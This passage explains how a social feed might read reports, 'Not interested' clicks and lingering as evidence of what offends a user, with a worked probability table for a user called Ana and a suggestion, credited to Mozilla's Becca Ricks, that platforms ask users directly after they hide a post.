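A single report is good evidence that something about a post was seriously wrong for the user, but reports are too rare to estimate a general level of sensitivity. A "Not interested" click justifies showing less of an author or subject, but not lowering the threshold for everything else. Lingering, replying and skipping provide almost no evidence about offence by themselves, though they may help predict what a person will read. The lack of any response is even weaker evidence, unless the service knows that the person read the post and uses the feedback buttons.

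A few explicit ratings make these signals easier to interpret. Ana's five ratings give an estimated hiding cut-off of about 1.67, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Suppose she then presses "Not interested" on a post. If we use the invented rates from the first table and count any post above her cut-off as offensive to her, the chance that this post offended her changes as follows.

| Post's average offensiveness | Chance before she presses | Chance after she presses |
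|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 99% |

If the post is mild, she was probably bored, so the system should leave her cut-off unchanged. If the post is severe, the press mostly confirms what the ratings already implied. The press is most useful when the post is borderline, because it then gives the system a good reason to lower the cut-off. Lingering on the same post would raise the chance that it offended her only from 30% to 47%, and that figure assumes that offence makes her linger more.

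If all five ratings were on one topic, they would help little in interpreting a button press on a post about another. People also use the buttons at different rates, so a service would have to learn Ana's by occasionally asking her about posts she had hidden and posts she had left alone.

Becca Ricks, a co-author of Mozilla's study, told Engadget that platforms could ask people what they want instead of just watching what they do. A good time to ask is right after someone hides a post, while it is fresh in their mind. Choosing between "offensive" and "just not interested" would take one more tap, and each "offensive" answer would add to the profile an explicit judgment about a post from the person's own feed.
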